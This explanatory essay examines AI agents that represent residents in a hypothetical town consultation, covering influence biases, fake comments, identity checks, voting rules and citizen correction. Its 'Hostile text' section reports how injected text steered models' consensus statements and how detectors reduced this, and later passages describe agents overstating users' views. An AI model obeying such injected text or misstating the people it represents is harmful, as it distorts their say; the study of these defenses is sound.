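Vera or Colin could end up with more say over Mill Street even if both agents convey their priorities accurately. Colin's agent might write longer messages, speak last or run on a stronger model. Some differences in influence are reasonable, because the disabled bay matters more to Vera than to anyone else. But if Vera and Colin swapped models, message lengths and speaking positions while keeping their own views and reasons, the council should get the same result.

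### What gives an agent more influence

To study these differences between agents, Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people. They lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. In each of the other 5,947, five agents divided a budget among four priorities on an AI policy topic, such as privacy or deepfakes. Each round, every agent sent one message, and then a separate AI writer drafted a new budget.

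The researchers randomized six things about each agent: the length of its messages (from 5 to 100 words), how cooperative it was, how analytical its arguments were, whether it asked for specific percentages, its place in the speaking order, and which of five models it ran on. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each agent's persona wanted, using the 100-point similarity scale described earlier.

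A citizen can have more influence on a result than someone whose preference is closer to it. Suppose five residents want to spend 20%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the Mill Street budget on parking, and the council takes the average, 40%. Vera, who wants 40%, gets what she asked for, but the average would have been 40% without her. Colin, who wants 60%, ends up 20 points from the result, but the average would have been 35% without him, so he raised it by 5 points.

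Randomization deals with this problem. Personas with long-winded agents had, on average, the same views as personas with terse ones, so holding popular opinions added equally to both groups' average closeness. Apart from chance, any difference between those averages must come from message length.

Five of the six factors mattered. Agents had more influence if they wrote more, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Only analytical style made no significant difference. The sizes below come from a parallel run of 6,000 discussions in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models:

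| Change to one agent | Gain in closeness, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Asks for the persona's own percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| Asks for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

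The first two figures extend the reported slopes, 0.36 points per ten words and 0.34 points per step of cooperativeness, over the whole range.

These gains are large compared with the gain from taking part at all. In the Gemini run, the final budget was on average 75.0% similar to what a persona wanted, while budgets from groups that the persona hadn't joined were 68.8% similar. Having an agent in the discussion therefore added 6.2 points, and long messages alone added more than half as much. If the effects simply add up, a wordy, stubborn agent that speaks last and states its numbers would get a budget almost 11 points closer to what its persona wanted than an agent with none of these advantages.

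The personas were simulated, and a single Gemini model wrote all the drafts. Another model might respond less to length or more to order. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if every resident's agent wrote 100 words, though the advantage would probably disappear and the council would have more to read.

### When people can't tell that their agent is weaker

Vera may not notice that a weaker agent has left her worse off. *Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a market that the company held among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the real goods.

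Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In the real market and one of these, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

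The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from all four versions. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Vera will see only one plan for Mill Street, so she'll have even less information to judge by. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to find out whether some residents had weaker agents.

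Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in the market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The employees chose their own instructions, and 69 people are too few to reveal a small effect, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that less cooperative agents have more influence in discussions.

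Because prices provide a common measure, a market like this can show that a better model gets real people better terms, but not how much a better model would change a plan for a street. A seller who dislikes an offer can wait for another buyer, and a bad deal mostly hurts the person whose agent made it. Mill Street will get only one plan, and residents without agents will also have to live with it. The council can also discount a slick argument, whereas nobody in the market could overrule a price.

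### Whether exaggeration pays

A resident who can't get a better agent may tell the one they have to exaggerate. If the council averages what the agents report, this can move the result closer to what the resident wants. Suppose Colin wants 30 parking spaces and Marta wants 10. Honest reports give an average of 20. If Colin claims to want 40, the average rises to 25, which is closer to his real preference. But Marta can answer by claiming to want none, which brings the average back to 20. Neither has gained anything, and the council now thinks they are 40 spaces apart instead of 20.

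*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models a related choice, in which two people decide how much to tell their agents. They can't lie, and telling an agent more takes effort. The agent fills any gaps with the language model's estimate of the typical view. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' reports.

In the earlier example, the estimate was 25 spaces and Colin wanted all 40. If neither he nor Marta briefs an agent, both agents report 25, which is 15 fewer than Colin wants. If Marta briefs hers well enough that it reports 16, the average falls to 20.5. Colin is now 19.5 spaces short and has more reason to brief his own agent. If Marta were replaced by a shopkeeper who agreed with Colin and whose agent reported 34, the average would rise to 29.5, and Colin could leave most of the briefing to the shopkeeper. Accordingly, the paper finds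 that people with conflicting preferences reveal more than people who agree.

The paper's model implies that residents with unusual needs have to do most of the explaining, while someone whose wishes are close to the language model's estimate can say nothing and still be represented well. The paper assumes that explaining takes everyone the same effort, but it would be harder for Nadia after a night shift than for someone with a free afternoon. The town could reduce this inequality by offering help with the interview.

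The best evidence on exaggeration itself comes from Anthis and colleagues, who told some agents to wait for the first draft and then demand more than their persona wanted. If the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent would ask for 100%. This worked better than giving no numbers. Compared with giving honest numbers, it worked significantly less well in the main run and no better in the Gemini run. Timing may be part of the reason, since the honest agents didn't have to wait for a draft. Still, an AI writer evidently doesn't reward exaggeration the way a simple average does.

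Colin also takes a risk if he exaggerates to his own agent. An agent that believes he needs all 40 spaces may reject a 30-space plan that he would gladly have accepted.

### Fake participants

A person who controls a thousand agents has a much bigger advantage than someone with a better model. The millions of fake comments in the 2017 American consultation on internet regulation predate today's language models. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) recounts how telecom companies hired public relations firms that submitted comments in the names of invented and dead people, and how New York later fined some of the companies involved.

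AI makes it much easier to give every comment its own wording. In June 2025 the air quality authority for the Los Angeles region was considering rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, had generated more than 20,000 comments against the rules, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, as Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports. Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote. Some people said the campaign had used their names without their knowledge, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign* (2026), and state lawmakers have asked for an investigation. A comment that AI drafted for a willing resident isn't fake, but the board couldn't tell from the text whether the named person had agreed to it.

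The problem has continued. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on American retirement savings and found that some carried the names of dead people.

People can sometimes inflate a comment count without inventing names. Until September 2026, the form on the American government's comment website asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public total. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.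 A town that let agents state how many residents they spoke for would repeat this mistake.

A 2026 California bill excludes AI systems from the "persons" with rights under the state's public records and open meetings acts, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1159*. Under the bill, an agent couldn't participate in its own right. Vera could probably still send a comment that her agent had drafted, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes such help as having made public participation easier.

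Counting people matters less if the authority looks only at arguments. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments, so an agency can treat ten thousand copies of one argument as a single argument. But agents on Mill Street would also rank plans and divide budgets, so every fake resident would change the result directly.

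### Proving that one person stands behind each agent

The town needs to know that the person behind an agent exists, lives there and has only one agent in the consultation. It could post every adult resident a code that registers one agent. This is cheap, but it could exclude people without a settled address, and someone else in the household might open the letter and use the code. If the council records which code went to whom, it can link Vera's name to everything her agent says about her health and her politics.

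A cryptographic method called a blind signature can break that link. An office checks Vera's identity once and signs a digital token without seeing its serial number, as if signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Her agent later presents the token to the council, which can verify the signature and check that nobody has used the token before. The council can't tell whose token it is, even if it compares records with the office.

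The token doesn't keep Vera anonymous if her agent asks for the bay outside her door. It also makes her harder to reach when the council wants to check something, unless she leaves a contact address that isn't linked to her name. The token proves only that a resident obtained it; she might have sold it, or a relative might be using it to run an agent she has never spoken to.

The town could detect some of this by contacting a random sample of participants. If it reached 100 people and all of them confirmed that they had authorized their agents, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of agents were unauthorized. The town can't leave people who don't reply out of the sample, because an invented resident won't reply either.

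The interviews are a bigger privacy risk than the identity check. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government could use the personal political information behind these agents to monitor, influence or control people, especially if it became more authoritarian. The thesis recommends that citizens control the models and data themselves, and that agents collect only the data they need. On Mill Street, the office that checks identities should therefore never receive the interviews, and the council should receive only what Vera has agreed to submit.

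### Hostile text

A verified resident can still cheat by submitting text meant to take control of the AI that reads it. Gudiño-Rosero studied this with the British discussions behind the Habermas Machine. For 62 of the policy questions, the researchers replaced one opinion with hostile text, had each of seven small language models write a consensus statement for the group, and checked whether the statement still took the same side. They used only cases where the model had correctly reflected the majority before the attack.

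Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. When the hostile text pushed for agreement, 79% of statements that had been ambiguous changed to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had expressed disagreement. Attacks in the other direction worked less often but followed the same pattern. In nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties rather than those of left-wing parties that want independence from the United Kingdom.

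Three defenses made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, less vulnerable to attacks. Without them, attacks changed 57.9% of its statements. A detector that deleted suspicious contributions reduced this to 47.7%. Replacing each remaining opinion with a position and a list of reasons then reduced it to 41.6%, and training the model to count the positions before writing reduced it further to 20.2%.

The detector found over 99% of the hostile texts and flagged no genuine opinions, so hostile text that got through can explain few of the remaining failures. More likely, the model miscounted the opinions that were left. Gudiño-Rosero notes that ordinary language models are bad at counting, so the town should use an ordinary program for that step.

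The full set of defenses also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If all of those changes were mistakes, the defenses would do more good than harm only when hostile text appeared in more than about 28% of groups. Better models may improve this balance, but attackers can study any public detector and learn to avoid it.

Deleting a contribution takes away all of its author's influence. If a dishonest company planted hostile text in the messages of Vera's agent, the detector would protect her neighbours from it, but Vera would lose her say in the consultation. The council should tell her what it removed and let her submit a clean version before the deadline.

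### Making agents more equal

Requiring everyone to use the same model has more evidence behind it than any other measure, though nobody has tested it in a real consultation. Influence differed less among the Gemini models than among models from different companies. In Project Deal, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from buyers with Haiku and $18.63 from buyers with Opus. But a common model leaves the effects of length, tone and speaking order in place, as the Gemini run showed. Requiring one would also stop residents from bringing their own agents and pull all their opinions toward the same default. The town could instead offer everyone one good model for free and let residents decline it.

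Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as letting each agent speak up to ten times whenever it likes, but haven't tested them. Their agents already had one message per round, and the wordier ones still gained influence, so a budget should limit words as well as messages. To avoid cutting off residents with complicated needs, the town could apply the limit only to the discussion and let the council read each resident's opening statement in full.

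Rotating the speaking order is also untested, since each agent kept its place throughout the experiment. Rotation would share the benefit of speaking last among the agents, but one of them would still speak last before the final draft. It might be better for all the agents to submit their final messages at once and for the AI writer to read them in several random orders. The Habermas Machine researchers similarly shuffled each set of opinions about twenty times.

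The advantage from giving numbers is easy to remove by having every agent state its citizen's percentages. Tone is harder to equalize, because an agent that refuses to compromise may be protecting a red line. The writer could work from a list of positions and reasons, as in the defenses against hostile text, instead of the original messages. This might stop longer or more forceful messages from having more influence, but nobody has tested it for that purpose, and the writer would not see Vera's own words.

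The town can test any of these measures before the consultation opens. It can run a trial discussion twice with the same volunteers' interviews, swapping the agents' models, message lengths and speaking positions the second time. Two discussions can end differently by chance, so the town also needs to repeat the trial a few times without swaps. If the plans differ more after a swap than between these repeats, the agents' differences are still affecting the result.

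## Combining the agents' contributions into one result

Aggregation, the step that turns many contributions into one result, can misrepresent people even when their agents made no mistakes. Suppose every agent on Mill Street reports its citizen's view accurately, and the council then publishes a single conclusion that residents want a safer, greener street with good access for everyone. Most residents would agree with that, but it doesn't mention Vera's parking bay, and an engineer could remove the bay without contradicting it. A vote can also mislead. If 55 of 100 residents prefer a plan without disabled bays and 45 prefer one with them, the plan without them wins, even if the 55 hardly care about the bays and 20 of the 45 can't use the street otherwise.

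The council has to decide what kind of result it wants:

| Form of result | What the council receives | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| One consensus statement | A position that most agents accept | Whatever only a minority needs |
| A set of statements | Several positions, each standing for a similar number of residents | Groups too small to earn a statement |
| A vote or budget | A decision or a list of projects | Reasons and conditions |
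| A map of disagreement | The main groups and where they differ | A recommendation |

### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine is the best-known system for writing a consensus statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). One language model drafts 16 statements from a small group's written opinions. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. After four runs, the members themselves rank the four winners. They then criticize the top-ranked statement, and the machine revises it using the same process.

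Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute the participants' approval more to the simulated election than to the drafting. They also report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

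Critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas, the philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, never thought deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to find agreement among positions that people wrote themselves, but not to write the agreement for them. Habermolt is further from this ideal than the Habermas Machine because its agents both write and rank the statements, so a statement can win before any citizen has read it.

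### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Both systems use the Schulze method. Suppose nine agents on Mill Street rank three statements. "Parking" would keep most of the spaces, "Lane" would build the cycle lane and protect the disabled bays, and "Trees" would plant as many trees as possible.

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Parking, Lane, Trees |
| 3 | Lane, Trees, Parking |
| 2 | Trees, Parking, Lane |

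Parking beats Lane by 6 to 3, Lane beats Trees by 7 to 2, and Trees beats Parking by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to one of the others, so pairwise victories alone don't produce a winner. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest victory. Lane reaches Parking through Trees with victories of 7 and 5, a chain of strength 5. Parking beats Lane directly with 6, so it ranks above Lane. Parking also reaches Trees through Lane with strength 6, while Trees beats Parking with only 5, so Parking ranks above Trees too and wins.

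The method uses only the order of the statements, so it can't take into account that any of the three agents in the middle row is protecting a red line.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that Schulze is the wrong voting rule for finding common ground, because it can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. Schulze selects the insulting statement if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones.

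They recommend choosing a statement from the "proportional veto core", which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. The core contains the statements that no group can block. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same large enough share of the available statements to it. Larger groups need a smaller share. For example, a group with 30% of the participants needs more than 70% of the statements. To find a statement in the core, the town could collect many statements, then repeatedly pick a resident at random and delete the remaining statement that resident likes least, until one is left. With enough statements, the last one will very probably be in the core or close to it.

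The veto depends heavily on who writes the statements. Suppose 20 of 100 residents need the disabled bays and the agents have proposed ten statements. To block a statement, all 20 must prefer more than eight of the others to it, so they can block only a statement that they all rank last. If two of the ten would remove the bays, one of them can survive. Opponents of the bays could therefore weaken the veto by submitting their demand several times in different words. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, which is hard to ensure on a platform where any agent can add statements.

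*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related rule that makes it harder for a minority to block an option that many people approve of. None of these rules can give Vera an individual veto, since a hundred such vetoes could leave the council with no plan. The council can still publish her red line next to the result.

### Ten methods on ten deliberations

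Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's deployed method with nine alternatives on ten of the platform's deliberations. Every method produced one statement per deliberation. To measure representativeness, the researchers had an AI judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then choose whether the method's statement or a baseline suited the agent better. A model had written the baseline in a single call. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the verdicts that stayed the same. A win rate above 50% means the judge chose the method's statement more often than the baseline.

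The judges also rated how actionable each statement was on a scale from 1 to 5. "Mill Street should protect disabled parking" would probably get a 2, because it gives a direction without specifics. To get a 4, a statement must include who will act, a specific action and at least one binding detail, as in "The council will keep the disabled bay outside number 12 at all hours."

| Method | Representativeness (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
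|---|---|---|
| Single call (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single call, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's deployed method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |

The counting rule made little difference. The judges also disagreed about the representativeness of a fifth method, a single call prompted to find the strongest position. In the other five methods, agents or a judge chose from a specially generated set of candidates, and all five lost to the baseline under both judges.

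Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, since a statement close to everybody's view tends to become generic. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from GPT-5.4 mini's scores. In Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, asking for specifics nearly doubled actionability and lowered representativeness by only six points. The judges disagree so much about the specific statements that their scores can't show whether people would feel represented by those statements.

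No citizens judged the statements. The judges also relied on the agents' profiles, so a statement could score well by matching a profile that was wrong about its user. Habermolt's statements had a further advantage because agents had written and ranked them over several weeks, while the other statements came from a single round.

Low and colleagues suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific. This could help the council, but the model might add details that nobody has accepted. If it changes "enough parking" to "20 spaces", Colin's agent has never agreed to that number. The agents should therefore compare the rewritten statement with the original before the council uses it.

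### A set of statements in proportion

The council could avoid much of this problem by accepting several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this that combines language models with the mathematics of voting. If five statements are to represent 100 residents, each should represent 20. A model searches for the statement that some group of 20 would rate most highly, counting only the lowest rating in the group. The method adds that statement to the set, removes those 20 residents and repeats the search with the rest.

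The method guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 residents would all give some possible statement a rating of 6, they cannot all be matched with statements they rate below 6. This protects the 20 residents who need the disabled bays from being ignored entirely, but only one of them has to get a 6. If only 15 residents needed the bays, the council would have to allow seven statements for the guarantee to cover them.

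The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In a test, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total number of words and divide them in proportion to how many people hold each opinion. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the words, because equal space would mislead the reader. Under this rule, the 20 residents who need the bays would get 100 words of a 500-word report, and Vera alone would get five.

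Fish and colleagues tested their method with people. They used 100 Americans' opinions on abortion to write five statements, then matched another 100 Americans to the statements in equal groups. In the second set of 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is much better evidence than an AI judge's score. But many people's views on abortion resemble one of a few familiar positions, and it may be harder to summarize the dozens of particular complaints that residents of a street have in five statements.

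### Votes and budgets

If the council has money to spend, it can let the agents vote on projects. The simplest rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports.

Suppose 100 residents have £100,000 to spend on Mill Street, or £1,000 each:

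| Project | Cost | Supporters | Most votes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lane | £54,000 | 60 | Funded | Funded |
| Trees | £40,000 | 55 of the same 60 | Funded | Not funded |
| Better disabled bays | £18,000 | 20 others | Not funded | Funded |
| Loading bay | £15,000 | The remaining 20 | Not funded | Funded |

Under the most-votes rule, the lane and the trees use up £94,000, and 40 residents get nothing. Under equal shares, the lane's supporters pay £900 each. The 55 who also want trees have only £5,500 left between them, which isn't enough for the trees. Each group of 20 has £20,000 and can pay for its own project.

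Majumdar and colleagues created more than 50,000 AI voters across 363 elections in a study published in its final form in February 2026. In the Swiss budget votes described earlier, the AI voters' winning projects matched the residents' 31.6% better under proportional rules than under the most-votes rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes a match more likely, but the proportional rules still did 22.8% better when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

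Majumdar and colleagues also removed the votes of residents who seemed likely to abstain, which caused some winning projects to lose. Adding AI votes in their place brought some of those projects back. With equal shares, AI votes restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement when they replaced residents with little interest in politics than when they replaced residents chosen at random. The models were old and worked from survey answers, and none of the residents controlled the AI that voted for them. The result suggests that AI representatives could be most useful to people who would otherwise not vote, but it doesn't show that those people would have endorsed the votes.

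The ballot's format also matters. People's choices were 97% consistent between formats such as approving projects and distributing points among them, while the four language models with reported averages were only 71% to 76% consistent. The town should therefore test agents on the exact ballot they will use.

Equal shares works well for a list of separate projects, but Mill Street can have only one layout. If one group wants a bay where another wants the cycle lane, dividing the money fairly won't settle who gets the space.

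### Reporting disagreement as a result

A council can also ask for an account of the disagreement and make the decision itself. Polis provides such an account by mapping clusters of opinion. In September, *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right.

KITA AI first creates stakeholder agents for a policy question, each with a demographic identity and a set of values. The agents then debate proposals. An agent that objects must quote the argument it disputes, so the software can record which claims conflict. If a conflict remains, the final report describes each position, the reasons behind it and its likely effects, judged by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

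The stakeholders are simulated, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the results as a consultation with the population. Their paper describes the system but doesn't measure how well it works. The town could still use the same form of report with real residents' agents, after changing one rule. In KITA AI's debates, an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes it. If Vera's agent were waiting for her to reply about the kerbs, its silence would count as conceding the objection. The town's software should mark an objection as open while an agent waits for its resident to reply.

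*EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, links every position to the same body of evidence. On Mill Street, this would help the council tell disagreements about facts, such as how many people use the disabled bays, from disagreements about whose needs should come first.

### What an official summary can leave out

Whatever method the council chooses, somebody usually has to summarize the result, and councillors may read only the summary. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited two summaries from Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, one on education and skills and the other on safety and public trust. The government had used language models to classify the responses, with people reviewing the work, and drew on the output when drafting its report.

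Mahajan used cosine similarity, the score described earlier for comparing texts. A participant's coverage is the similarity between their response and the closest of the summary's six sentences:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ represents participant i's response and sⱼ represents sentence j. Mahajan counted participants as effectively excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. This applied to 16.9% of 2,496 participants on education and 15.3% of 2,757 on trust.

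Those totals are not very informative by themselves, because the cut-off largely determines them. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% always fall more than one standard deviation below the average, however good the summary is. Who was excluded matters more. On education, the audit classed 79% of a group that criticized educational technology as excluded, but nobody in a group that wanted workforce skills. On trust, the figure was 88% for a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, and zero for a group that discussed how to build public trust in AI. The order of the groups stayed the same when Mahajan changed the cut-off.

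The pattern has exceptions. Fewer than 1% of a group sceptical about AI in education counted as excluded, compared with half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. Low coverage also doesn't prove exclusion. Mahajan acknowledges that "concerns about job displacement" may fairly summarise, in quite different words, a claim that AI will destroy the teaching profession. The audit can't show whether the models or the officials left out the dissent.

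Mahajan also compared the summaries with six responses chosen at random. On average, the random responses covered participants better than the official summary did, scoring 0.565 versus 0.514 on education and 0.579 versus 0.533 on trust. Style may explain some of this gap, since members of the public probably write more like one another than like a government report. Short responses also had lower coverage, which is worrying for Vera, who makes her whole case in one sentence.

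### Publishing minority positions and tracing claims

*Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for documents that guide AI models, offers a useful format for lasting disagreements. A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts with the same standing, and a scheduled review checks whether people still disagree. Equal standing could make a small group look large, as in the example of nine people against one, so the town should print the number of people who support each text next to it.

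NCDD's *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation* lists the ability to trace what happened to one's input among the benefits AI could bring to citizens. Mahajan's open-source tool already links the claims in a summary to the most similar responses. The town could combine the two ideas in the following procedure:

1. Give every contribution a number that doesn't reveal its author. Split it into separate claims, each with a position, a reason and the citizen's own words.
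2. Apply the chosen voting rule with an ordinary program, and publish the rule and the totals.
3. For each position, count the residents who support it, oppose it or have no view, and those for whom it is a red line.
4. Write a minority text for every position outside the main result that at least 5% of residents hold or that is a red line for anyone. Build it from the words of the people who hold it.
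5. Link each sentence of the summary to the contributions that support it. A person should check these links, because similarity scores can match a claim with its opposite. Remove any sentence that has no supporters.
6. Work back from the contributions to the summary. List every claim that no sentence covers, and give a reason for leaving it out.

The counts for 100 residents might look like this:

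| Position | Support | Oppose | No view | Red line for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the lane and keep 25 ordinary spaces | 58 | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Keep every disabled bay where it is | 47 | 6 | 47 | 20 |

In a vote between complete plans, keeping the bays could have looked like a losing minority's demand. When that demand is counted separately, it has few opponents, and the council may be able to build the lane and keep the bays. The last step also helps people notice claims that software can't easily classify. If an official leaves out Vera's request because "accessibility" seems to cover it, the list will show that decision, and a councillor can ask whether accessibility includes the bay outside number 12.

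## Letting citizens check and correct what was said for them

A councillor can trace a sentence in the summary back to the words that Vera's agent submitted, but only Vera can say whether those words were right. The town can easily give her a button to correct them, but getting her to use it is much harder. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. Low and Duys admit that they first designed revision as an afterthought, and they now think that bringing people back is at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

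Habermolt does remind people, through the weekly email described earlier. The email leads with the riskiest action, which is a sensible use of a busy person's attention, and the user can edit that action, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. But an active agent may do a lot in a week that the email doesn't mention. Low and colleagues suggest more frequent messages, prompts while people are already on the platform, and special warnings for the riskiest actions. Residents of Mill Street have more at stake than Habermolt's users did and would probably check more often, though the council shouldn't rely on that.

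### What people corrected

Habermolt's log for one 22-day period contains 48 completed reviews by only 13 users, each ending with the user approving the item, editing it or having the agent revise it. Where users explained what was wrong, 15 criticisms led to 9 saved revisions. About half of the criticisms followed a one-time email from Low and colleagues about actions they had picked by hand as likely misrepresentations, so the log is weak evidence of how people behave without prompting.

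Some users toned down claims that their agent had stated too strongly, for example by changing its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents had been instructed to avoid hedging, which probably encouraged these overstatements. Other users wanted to add a second position that their agent had left out, and one couldn't understand the agent's expert prose at all.

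Asking the agent for a new version didn't always help. One user objected to an argument for world government on the grounds that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent's new draft accepted the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Vera should therefore be able to type a correction herself and see the old and new versions side by side.

### Errors, changes of mind and earlier contributions

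When a user edits an opinion, Habermolt can't distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. The town needs to know which it was, because only a mistake counts against the agent. Low and colleagues suggest asking people when they make the edit. On Mill Street, the council could also use the answers to set separate deadlines, accepting changes of mind until the consultation closes and corrections of agents' errors until it makes its decision. A resident who dislikes the result might then call a change of mind an error, so someone would have to check late claims against the interview.

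Correcting an agent on Habermolt also doesn't change what it has already said elsewhere. Suppose Vera's agent wrongly recorded that a bay round the corner would do, then relied on this in an opinion, a reply to Colin and two rankings. Vera notices the mistake in the opinion and corrects it. This updates her agent's memory, but she still has to find and correct the reply and the rankings herself, which takes more work the more her agent has done for her.

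If each contribution listed the numbers of the memory entries it was based on, the software could show Vera all four contributions as soon as she corrected the entry. It should let her approve each change, since an automatic rewrite might introduce new errors.

### Why silence isn't approval

The 83 Habermolt users who never revised an opinion may have been satisfied with their agents, ignored the emails, or forgotten that an agent was still speaking for them. If 5 of 100 residents on Mill Street correct their agents, the council can't tell how many agents made mistakes unless it knows how many residents checked. The number would be five if everyone checked, but about 50 if only ten residents did and their agents were typical.

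Financial auditors have a similar problem when they ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe. They can request a reply in every case, or only if the figure is wrong. *AS 2310*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, says that the second kind of request generally provides significantly less evidence. The 2023 Federal Register notice of the new standard adds that such requests are not sufficient by themselves. An email that Vera needs to answer only if something is wrong is a request of this kind. The town should publish how many contributions residents approved, how many they corrected and how many they never checked, without counting the unchecked ones as approved.

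### When to ask for approval

The town can choose among several arrangements, or combine them:

| Arrangement | Effect on speed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vera approves everything before submission | Every round waits for her | She approves without reading |
| Vera has a week to object before the result becomes final | One wait at the end | Other agents have already responded to a mistake |
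| Vera approves only concessions and answers to new questions | Some rounds wait for her | Errors in routine messages get through |
| Vera can withdraw a contribution, and the town recounts | No wait unless somebody withdraws | She notices too late |

Suppose Vera's agent writes 36 messages in a week, and three of them make a concession or answer a new question. Opinions on Habermolt are two to four sentences long, and Vera could check a message of that length in about a minute. A concession might take her three minutes, because she has to weigh what she would lose against what she would get. Approving every message would take her 33 + 9 = 42 minutes a week, while approving only the three important ones would take 9 minutes. For 100 residents, approving every message would take 70 hours a week, and approving only the important ones would take 15.

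Forty-two minutes is far less than a weekend, but Vera will probably have stopped reading carefully by the thirtieth message. Zhao (2026) raises the same concern in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and recommends letting a person approve a clearly defined batch of actions at once. Vera could, for instance, approve a list of reasons that her agent may repeat in its replies.

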